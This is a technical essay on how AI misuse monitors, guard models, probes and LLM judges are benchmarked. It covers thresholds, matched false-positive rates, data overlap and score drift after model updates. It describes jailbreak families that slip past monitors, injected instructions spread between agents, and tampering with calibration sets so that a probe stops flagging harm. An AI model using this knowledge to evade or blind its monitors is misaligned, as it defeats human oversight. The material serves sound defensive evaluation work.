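In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the F1 scores of two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, peaked near a threshold of 0.1. *SEA-SafeguardBench* also tested Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model instructed to classify the prompts, and its F1 barely changed with the threshold. Comparing all three at the usual 0.5 therefore puts the two guard models at a disadvantage but hardly affects Gemma. The benchmark's main ranking avoids this problem by using AUPRC. However, the peak at 0.1 is an oracle result, and a lower threshold also causes more false alarms, so the finding doesn't justify using 0.1 in a product.

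Google's team compared guard models in a less even way in *ShieldGemma* (2024). For models that return probabilities, including its own, the team reported "optimal F1", which normally means an oracle threshold. For models that return only a verdict, it reported plain F1. WildGuard, a competing guard model, was in the second group. The abstract gives ShieldGemma a 4.3-point lead over WildGuard, which is the average difference in F1 on two public test sets:

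| Test set | ShieldGemma 9B, optimal F1 | WildGuard, plain F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.821 | 0.721 | +0.100 |
| ToxicChat | 0.694 | 0.708 | −0.014 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.715 | +0.043 |

WildGuard won on ToxicChat even without a tuned threshold. An oracle threshold raised the median F1 of Guo and colleagues' monitor by 0.143, more than three times ShieldGemma's lead. Their monitor and data were different, so this doesn't prove that ShieldGemma's lead is an artefact, but the comparison can't rule that out.

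The team took the baselines' scores on the public sets from earlier papers, and at least one of them looks wrong for a column headed "optimal F1". On ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation API has an F1 of 0.254 and an AUPRC of 0.588. If no threshold gives an F1 above F, then the precision at any TPR above F/2 can be at most

F × TPR / (2 × TPR − F),

and never more than 1. With F = 0.254, the largest possible area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.32. An AUPRC of 0.588 requires a best F1 of at least 0.46. So either the two figures describe different data or versions of the API, or the 0.254 comes from a default threshold and understates the API's best F1 by at least 0.2.

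The GPT-4 results also suggest that unequal threshold tuning may have inflated ShieldGemma's lead. On the public sets, where GPT-4 had F1 scores but no AUPRC, ShieldGemma 9B led it by an average of 6.4 points. On Google's own test sets, the team obtained probabilities from GPT-4 and could tune its threshold too. ShieldGemma's lead on those sets was 1.8 points for prompts and 4.0 for responses, even though Google had trained it on similar data. The claimed lead of 10.8 points over Llama Guard is more reliable because it is a difference in AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

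Default thresholds can distort a comparison much more than this. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, ran 12 detectors of AI-written text on a shared benchmark of over six million texts. They measured each detector's FPR on human writing at a threshold of 0.5, then adjusted the thresholds to give an FPR of 5% and compared the detectors again. These are seven of the 12:

| Detector | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | AI texts detected at 5% FPR |
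|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.0% | 66.5% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 79.6% |
| Originality | 0.25% | 85.0% |
| RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | 15.8% | 44.8% |
| FastDetectGPT | 23.2% | 73.6% |
| LLMDet | 96.0% | 35.0% |
| GLTR | 99.3% | 62.6% |

At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flags nearly all human writing and presumably nearly all AI writing too. A paper that reported only the share of AI texts detected would rank GLTR near the top. Binoculars, whose score is a ratio rather than a probability, needs a threshold of about 0.09 for a false positive rate of 5%, so it probably detects very little at 0.5.

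Dugan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of text, using the same human texts that they tested on. For the RoBERTa detector, the thresholds ran from 0.007 for scientific abstracts to 0.998 for recipes. The detection rates are therefore too optimistic for anyone who has to use one threshold everywhere. The comparison between detectors is still much fairer than one that uses a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, because every detector's thresholds were set the same way. ZeroGPT was an exception, since no threshold brought its FPR down to 5% on several kinds of text, and the researchers marked its results to show this.

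### Training on the test set's own sources

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much better a monitor scores when its training and test data come from the same sources. Fomin collected 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injected instructions, attempts to extract a password, and harmless emails and questions. Fomin trained linear probes to separate the malicious prompts from the harmless ones.

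The usual test is cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes prompts to both the training and the test data. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one. (Two of the datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them, which left 17.)

| Model the probe reads | AUROC, shared sources | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
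| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, shared sources inflated the AUROC by 8.4 points. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, that would raise the TPR at an FPR of 1% from about 34% to about 92%.

The likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe can therefore label a company's old emails harmless by recognising their style, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations as the Llama probe, and it correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time.

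Part of the 8.4 points may come from pooling. The AUROC for left-out datasets pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and if their scales differ, that alone would lower it. But accuracy also fell within individual datasets, by 1 to 25 percentage points on the six that came with official test sets.

A classifier trained on the same datasets it is tested on has an advantage over a baseline that wasn't. If a paper reports an AUROC of 0.99 for its own probe and 0.91 for a guard model used as released, the two could be equally good on new data. A sign of this problem is that the same dataset name appears in the descriptions of the training data and the test data. ShieldGemma's 10,500 training examples and 4,500 test examples came from one collection, and the paper acknowledges that this put GPT-4 at a disadvantage in part of the comparison.

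The cleanest fix is to leave whole datasets out of training. Researchers can also train the baseline on the same data, or at least report the affected results separately, as *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) does for WildGuard and Aegis, two guard models whose training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same names. RAID's public leaderboard also lists detectors trained on RAID's data separately from the others.

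### One verdict against a range of scores

A classifier that returns only yes-or-no verdicts has a single operating point. Software computes its AUROC by drawing straight lines from that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC plot, and the area underneath equals the balanced accuracy. If the example monitor returned only its verdicts at a threshold of 2.33, its AUROC would drop from 0.95 to 0.745 without any change in its decisions.

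A classifier that outputs only a verdict, without a score, can't be tuned properly. To lower its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, a company would have to ignore nine in ten of its alarms at random, which would cut the true positive rate from 50% to 5%. With scores, the company could raise the threshold instead, and the true positive rate would fall only to 22%.

This mostly affects judges. Fomin compared the Llama probe with a judge, Llama 3.1 8B itself, that answered "safe" or "unsafe", and argued that such a judge has only fixed operating points. That is true of the written answer, but Llama is an open model, so anyone running it can read the probabilities behind the answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this score for a judge that answers yes or no:

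score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where each P adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express that answer. The paper's main results compare new methods with this score and leave out the sampled verdict, because a verdict throws away most of the information about ranking. Hu used the same approach to get graded scores from WildGuard, the model that Google's team had treated as giving only verdicts.

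Some companies hide these probabilities, in which case researchers can ask the judge for a rating. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tried several formats with Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured partial AUROC at low FPRs:

| What the judge returned | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 0.27 |
| Average of five yes-or-no answers | 0.495 |
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 0.905 |

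The rating did far better than the average of five answers, at a fifth of the cost. A scale from 1 to 100 added little, because models tend to answer in multiples of five. A paper that plots a smooth ROC curve for its own monitor but a single point for its judge may therefore be comparing a good monitor with a poorly prompted judge.

### Prompts, settings and policies

The wording of the question matters as well. Fomin gave the Llama judge four sets of instructions and tested each on 10,054 prompts, some with injected instructions and some harmless:

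| Monitor | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, general safety question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, question names injected instructions | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, three examples included | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe, threshold of 0.5 | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Naming the attack doubled the TPR and also lowered the FPR, so the general question was a worse prompt. Fomin still used it for the judge in the main comparison, where the probe leads by 57 points. The lead shrinks to 22 points when the judge's prompt includes three examples, at almost the same FPR. Fomin warns that testing a judge with a single prompt can be misleading. Fomin also tried a fifth version, in which the judge reasoned before answering, but dropped it because the output ended before the judge reached a verdict. Allowing longer answers might have fixed that.

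Even trivial choices can move a judge's operating point. In Hu's prompt, A meant flagging the content and B meant leaving it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Probes used as baselines need similar care. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position for the Llama probe, and the average accuracy on left-out datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. A researcher who tried only one layer for a baseline probe could easily understate its accuracy by several points.

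Equal effort is hard to define exactly because writing a prompt and training a probe are different kinds of work. A reasonable rule is to use the same development data for every method, try a similar number of variants of each, and choose the final variants before running the test. Papers that break this rule often describe an extensive search for the new method and "default settings" for the baselines.

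Extra effort can't help a baseline that was built to detect something else. Hu ran ten moderation models on seven benchmarks and found that ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of the harmful items in the six benchmarks used for guard models. Hu points out that ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks, has 14. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. That result matters to a company that needs all 14 categories, but it is weak evidence of how well ShieldGemma detects the harms it was designed for. Because of this kind of mismatch, Hu left the seventh benchmark, on everyday morality, out of the guard models' results.

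Models that read a written policy can adapt more easily than fixed guard models, which gives them an advantage. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard reports tests of these models on the company's 2022 moderation data, using its internal policies, one of which it had adapted. The larger model had an F1 of 82.9%, against 79.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. On ToxicChat, with a short hand-written prompt based on some of those policies, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher, with 81.0% against 79.3%. The report gives no false positive rates for either test, so readers can't tell whether the models differed in their effective thresholds or in how well they recognised harm.

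A near-zero detection rate in one category is often a sign that the classifier was built for a different policy. One commercial detector in Fomin's tests caught none of the plain harmful requests, but its developers had trained it to find injected instructions. Researchers should report results by category and include at least one baseline built for each.

### Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate

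Fomin's results also show how much a comparison can change once both monitors have the same FPR. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta for jailbreaks and injected instructions, had an FPR of 0.4% on harmless prompts. The Llama probe had an FPR of 6.8% at its default threshold, so Fomin also tested it at a threshold that brought its FPR down to 0.4%:

| Type of attack | PromptGuard 2, 0.4% FPR | Probe, 6.8% FPR | Probe, 0.4% FPR |
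|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Injected instructions | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

At the default threshold, the probe beats PromptGuard by more than 20 points on jailbreaks and injected instructions, but it loses on both at the same FPR. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports in its conference abstract that PromptGuard, Llama Guard and the Llama judge all fail on indirect attacks, detecting 7% to 37% of them. The 37% is PromptGuard's, and the probe catches only 20.5% of the same attacks when it raises as few false alarms as PromptGuard.

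The full paper lists among its contributions that probes outperform all three baselines on indirect attacks at a matched FPR. Its own figures support this for Llama Guard and the judge but contradict it for PromptGuard. At Llama Guard's FPR of 3.0%, the probe catches 60.4% of injected instructions and Llama Guard catches 27.4%. At the judge's FPR of 4.4%, the probe catches 64.9% and the judge catches 7.1%, although a better prompt for the judge would have narrowed that gap.

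Matching the FPR only works if the harmless prompts used for matching suit the intended use. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that counts the monitored model's own refusals as alarms. It uses two kinds of difficult harmless prompt, some with alarming words and some written in the style of a jailbreak. When the FPR was matched on the prompts with alarming words, a linear probe flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style prompts, while the model refused only 4%. When the FPR was matched on the jailbreak-style prompts instead, the same probes detected fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. A paper could report only the comparison that favours its probes and still truthfully call it "matched".

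Matching the FPR is harder when the baseline's scores come from someone else's publication. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, sets the detector's threshold on each dataset to match the FPR that a competitor, Lakera, had published. Lakera had published no FPR for three datasets, so the vendor assumed 1%. The vendor also acknowledges that it picked these thresholds on the same rows it then scored, which slightly overstates its F1. Running the competitor's product on the same cases, where its terms allow it, would avoid both problems.

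When researchers can run every monitor themselves, they should use the same calibration set, false-alarm budget and threshold-setting rule for all of them. The realised FPRs will still differ a little. Two copies of the example monitor with realised FPRs of 0.8% and 1.3% would have TPRs of about 47% and 54%, and readers would need the realised FPRs to see why identical monitors differed by seven points. Researchers can also compare the monitors at exactly equal FPRs on the test data, labelling this an oracle result, to show whether the ranking depends on the small differences in FPR.

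### Paired intervals

Testing monitors on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise, because a case that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. Suppose monitor A flags 110 of 200 problem cases and monitor B flags 100, a difference of 5 percentage points. Testing them on separate sets of 200 would give a 95% interval of about ±10 points for the difference, which is too wide to tell which monitor is better.

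On the same 200 cases, only those on which the monitors disagree matter. If A alone flags x cases and B alone flags y, the standard error of the difference in TPR is

√(x + y − (x − y)² / n) / n,

where n is the number of problem cases. With x = 15 and y = 5, this is 2.2 points, and the interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.3. The same data now suggest that A is better at these thresholds.

That formula treats the thresholds as fixed. Researchers can include the uncertainty in choosing them by using a bootstrap. They draw a new calibration set and a new test set from the originals, with replacement, then reset both thresholds, recalculate both TPRs and record the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Each repetition has to use the same drawn cases for both monitors, and prompts from the same template should be drawn as a group. If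 each monitor has its own interval and the two overlap, that doesn't show the monitors are equally good, because separate intervals ignore the pairing.

### Judging a product at the threshold it ships with

A developer might reply that this matching is artificial. Customers install a product with its default threshold, many never change it, and some products return only a verdict. A poor default makes the product poor, and a benchmark should show that.

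Testing at the default threshold makes sense for anyone deciding whether to install a product without changing it. RAID's results at a threshold of 0.5 are a useful warning to someone about to download one of those detectors and run it on students' essays. But a test at the default threshold can't show which method better separates problem cases from harmless ones, or support a claim that a new technique improves on an old one. It is also a poor test of a product such as Google's ShieldGemma, whose developers recommend that customers set their own threshold.

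Even a test of products as shipped has to treat them alike. The new monitor's developers have to fix its threshold before the test, and the results have to include both error rates. At their default thresholds, the Llama probe catches 22.7 percentage points more jailbreaks than PromptGuard 2, but its FPR is 6.4 points higher. If those rates held in a million conversations containing 1,000 jailbreaks, the probe would catch 227 more jailbreaks and raise about 64,000 more false alarms. A company should then prefer the probe at its default threshold only if missing a jailbreak is at least 280 times as bad as a false alarm.

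If the baseline returns only verdicts, the researcher can still set the new monitor's threshold so that its FPR matches the baseline's on a shared calibration set, then compare their TPRs on new cases. This comparison lets the researcher answer both the customer's question and the scientific one, but only at the FPR the baseline's developer chose.

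## Misuse monitors: whether the threshold holds on real traffic

Shifting all of the example monitor's scores by the same amount changes neither its AUROC nor its balanced accuracy at an oracle threshold. But if every score rises by one standard deviation, the threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 9.2% instead of 1%, or about 92,000 false alarms per million conversations instead of 10,000. If every score falls by one standard deviation, the TPR drops from 50% to 16%. That failure is harder to notice because false alarms almost disappear and missed misuse prompts no complaints.

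Researchers have measured shifts like these when prompts came from real users instead of a curated collection, when prompts got much longer, and when developers updated the monitored model.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak monitors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, and scores how unusual the pattern is. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients (the changes that training on it would make to the model) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The fourth monitor is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts.

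They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed:

| Monitor | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
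| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the FPR to about 9%, but most of these figures are higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR, so the type of calibration prompt mattered as well as the number.

The reference data for MTK and the probe included Dolly prompts. Both gave other Dolly prompts low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This can't fully explain the excess false positives, because GradSafe also exceeded its false-positive limit on all four models.

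The Dolly thresholds also made detection look better than it was. These are the linear probe's average TPRs over twelve families of jailbreak:

| Model | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A paper that used Dolly both to set the threshold and to measure the FPR could truthfully report that the Llama 2 probe catches 95% of jailbreaks at an FPR of about 5%. On real users' prompts, the FPR at that threshold is 19.8%.

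### A high AUROC with almost no detection

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but left some families of jailbreak almost undetected. One is SAA, which wraps a harmful request in a template and adds a suffix designed to get past the model's training. Another is AutoDAN, which uses jailbreak templates evolved by a program. A third translates requests into Zulu.

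| Attack | Model | MTK's AUROC | MTK's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |

Llama 3's TPR was 0.2% at its realised FPR of 3.2%, despite an AUROC of 0.918. If scores for attacks and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spreads, that AUROC would give a TPR of about 55% at the same FPR. The TPR can be much lower when the attacks all get similar scores. For example, if every SAA prompt had the same score and 8.2% of harmless prompts scored higher, the AUROC would still be 0.918, but the TPR would be zero at any FPR below 8.2%.

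On Llama 2, the scores for SAA attacks seem to cluster in a narrow range. As the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK's true positive rate on these attacks rose from 11.4% to 100%. Catching all of them would therefore add about 22,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure. MTK ranks the attacks above most harmless prompts, but below the few high-scoring harmless prompts that determine the threshold. In a ranking failure, the scores don't separate the attacks from harmless prompts. On Llama 3, the linear probe's AUROC for SAA attacks was 0.586, and HiddenDetect's was 0.090, so HiddenDetect scored the attacks below most harmless prompts. A larger false-alarm budget can fix an operating-point failure, but a ranking failure needs a better score or a second monitor. A simple check for improbable text flagged every SAA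 prompt on three of the four models, but it missed most of the other attacks, and its false alarms would also count against the budget.

The original SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests. On Llama 3, MTK still caught only 0.7% of these prompts, compared with 96.9% without the suffix.

Operating-point failures were common. In 11 of the 16 combinations of monitor and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. Tightening the budget to 1% made the gap between AUROC and detection much wider, as the averages for Llama 3 show:

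| Monitor | AUROC | TPR, 5% budget | TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the highest average true positive rate (TPR) that any of the four monitors reached on any model was the probe's 41.6%. Ranking MTK, GradSafe and the probe by AUROC reverses their order by TPR at that FPR. These results don't reliably rank the methods, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to Llama 3. A 1% FPR is also only five false alarms in 500 prompts. The TPRs may be too high as well, because the attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had adjusted to evade these monitors.

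### How much the reference prompts matter

MTK's scores depend on a random seed, which determines the reference prompts, the sample of attacks, and some random steps in the scoring. MTK's developers released one seed for each of four models. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these with about 50 seeds per model and found that the released seed had the second-highest average AUROC for Llama 2 and the highest for the other three models. If the four seeds had been chosen at random, the chance that all of them would rank in the top two would be about 1 in 400,000. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose them.

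AUROC understates how much the seed can matter. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA attack with the released seed, but its median true positive rate across 50 seeds was 30.3%. The true positive rate ranged from 0% to 100% even when the researchers changed only the reference prompts, while the average AUROC stayed fairly stable.

They also replaced 200 of the 600 malicious prompts that came from one dataset in the reference set with prompts resembling SAA attacks. On Llama 3, this raised the TPR on SAA attacks from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the TPR on SAA attacks fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who patches a monitor against one attack therefore has to recheck all the others at the recalibrated threshold.

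### New requests for agents

A new kind of harmless request can also make a threshold fail. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a monitor designed to catch AI agents that pass injected instructions on to other agents. The monitor measures how much an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent has read, because a copied instruction produces a high overlap.

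Xiao had two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, write harmless email replies. For each model, Xiao used 192 replies to set a threshold for DonkeyRail that allowed at most three false alarms, and there were none. On 192 new replies per model, with different request templates and record formats, DonkeyRail flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). Of 19 Luna replies that made two later agents carry out an injected instruction, DonkeyRail caught 11 at its default threshold of 0.5 but only one at the stricter, calibrated threshold.

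The 192 calibration replies came from just 24 request templates, so they may provide little more evidence than 24 independent cases would. With no alarms in 24 cases, the true FPR could be as high as 11.7% at 95% confidence. Chance could therefore explain Luna's 7.8%, but is unlikely to explain Sol's 35.9%.

At the default threshold, almost all the false alarms were on replies where the user had asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template. Such requests made up half of the harmless cases in Xiao's test, and DonkeyRail's FPR in practice would depend largely on how often real users make them.

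Xiao also found that the published FPRs for 21 versions of DonkeyRail came from interpolating along the ROC curve instead of counting the cases above the threshold. One version had a published FPR of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5, but only 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%, scored that high.

### Image monitors and a second benchmark

Thresholds for image monitors have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that take images and text whether each input was unsafe, and used the probability of "unsafe" as the score. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on the training part of UnsafeBench, an image dataset, then tested those thresholds on new UnsafeBench images and on HoliSafe-Bench, where each case combines an image with a written question.

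| Score | Average FPR, UnsafeBench | Average FPR, HoliSafe-Bench | Range across models, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 wordings of the question | 6.0% | 17.4% | 2.6–27.0% |
| Same average, with calibrated probabilities | 6.0% | 17.4% | 2.6–27.0% |
| One wording | 5.4% | 17.4% | 0.4–52.1% |
| One wording, selected and calibrated together | 5.1% | 19.5% | 0.6–31.2% |

The average of 17.4% hides both over-flagging and under-flagging. With a single uncalibrated wording, one model flagged 52.1% of the safe inputs. Another flagged only 0.4% of the safe inputs, but caught only 0.2% of the unsafe ones.

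Calibrating the averaged probabilities on UnsafeBench didn't help, because it left the order of the scores unchanged, as with Claude's phishing scores. Weng and colleagues compared 127,428 decisions made with and without this calibration, and none differed.

### Long prompts and error weights at Google

Google's probes for cyber attacks faced a more extreme change in their input. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, by minimising this error on the validation data:

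(50 × FPR on ordinary traffic + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

One percentage point of FPR therefore counts as much as ten points of miss rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, one missed attack counts about 100 times as much as one false alarm. For the example monitor, the rule would give a threshold of about 2.15, with an FPR of 1.6% and a TPR of 57%. The rule sets no limit on the FPR, so a worse monitor could have a higher FPR.

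They then tested the probes on long prompts, most of them close to a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with computer code:

| Monitor | FPR, short | FPR, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
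| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Long prompts diluted the attacks for both the linear probe and the attention probe, which takes an average but learns to give some tokens more weight. MultiMax's scores instead tend to rise with prompt length. It scores the tokens in 20 different ways and adds up the highest score from each, and the highest of a million scores tends to be higher than the highest of a thousand. If each token of a harmless prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger one 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

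The rolling attention probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It worked much better on long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their later experiments. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

No single false positive rate (FPR) describes these probes. The MultiMax probe's FPR of 1.12% was accurate for short prompts but would have been very misleading about its performance on large codebases.

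The error weights also affected which monitor looked best. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks, and they published both sets of results. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error on the test data, at 2.04%, and the rolling attention probe came sixth, at 2.64%. With a weight of 1, the rolling attention probe came second, at 0.88%, and Flash fell to eighth, at 1.32%, although its verdicts were the same. The ordinary attention probe came third at that weight, even though it missed 92% of the long attacks. A company that would weight the errors differently can therefore learn more from the separate error rates than from the weighted total.

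### When the developer updates the model

Updating a model changes the activations that a probe reads, even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set their thresholds for an FPR of 1%. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. The table gives five of their 18 main results. A base model is one its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions.

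| Update | FPR after / FPR before | TPR before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, a later training step | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

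In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is slightly higher than dividing these averages would give because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) The update from Mistral Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 instead halved the TPR. A company that watched only AUROC would have missed both problems.

The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine results where the update started from a base model and the prompts were unformatted. In the other nine, which mostly involved updates to chat models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Companies rarely deploy base models, so the second set is a better guide to routine updates. But Shire and Kim also changed the data and the prompt format between the two sets, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion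 parameters.

Safety training may be especially likely to make a threshold miss its target false positive rate (FPR). After 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data, the FPR of a probe on Mistral 7B reached 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to at most 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Most of these changes resemble the example monitor's. In 90% of 63 comparisons from the second set, shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5. Shifting the scores without stretching them was that accurate in 73%.

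### Recalibrating on recent traffic

The simplest repair is to score a fresh set of harmless prompts and reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold, the FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine results for base models. This works if the stored prompts resemble the harmless prompts the monitor will receive next. Resetting the threshold on Dolly would have done little to help the users in Tehabsim and colleagues' test.

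The stored prompts also have to be protected from tampering. Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a calibration set of 1,000. Those ten took up the 1% of prompts that could be flagged, which pushed the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. The probes then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Attacks in recent traffic cause a similar problem. If a company keeps the share of traffic it flags constant, the monitor becomes less sensitive when attacks become more common. With a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic, the example monitor has a TPR of 42% when attacks are 1% of traffic and 19% when they are 5%. When Shire and Kim simulated the same increase while keeping the flagged share constant across an update, the TPR fell to between 20% and 32%. Checking the highest-scoring calibration cases by hand would avoid most of this loss of sensitivity.

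### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adds a guarantee to the choice of threshold. For false alarms, the rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of harmless calibration cases, k is how many of them the threshold flags and α is the budget. With 1,000 cases and a budget of 1%, k can be at most 9. The FPR then averages no more than 1% over all the calibration sets a company might have drawn. For the one it actually drew, the FPR still exceeds 1% about 46% of the time, so a company that wants more assurance needs the stricter Neyman-Pearson rule described earlier.

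The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the calibration cases and the new harmless cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. A random sample of last week's harmless traffic satisfies this if next week's traffic comes from the same mix. Dolly prompts and ToxicChat prompts don't satisfy it, and the formula's output doesn't show when the assumption fails.

Weighted conformal methods try to correct for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. The correct weight for a case is the density ratio, or how common such cases are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. The method has to estimate this ratio well, and the calibration data must include some cases of every kind that now appears. For example, if the calibration data contains only short prompts, reweighting them can't show how a monitor scores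 a million tokens of code.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a weighted method on four safety classifiers. The method gives each prompt a set of plausible labels, and its coverage is the share of prompts whose set contains the correct one. A logistic regression estimated the weights by learning to tell old prompts from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, it separated them perfectly, so every old prompt got the minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. Compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong tested this fix on only one kind of shift, a change over time, and it does not guarantee coverage because the weights are estimates.

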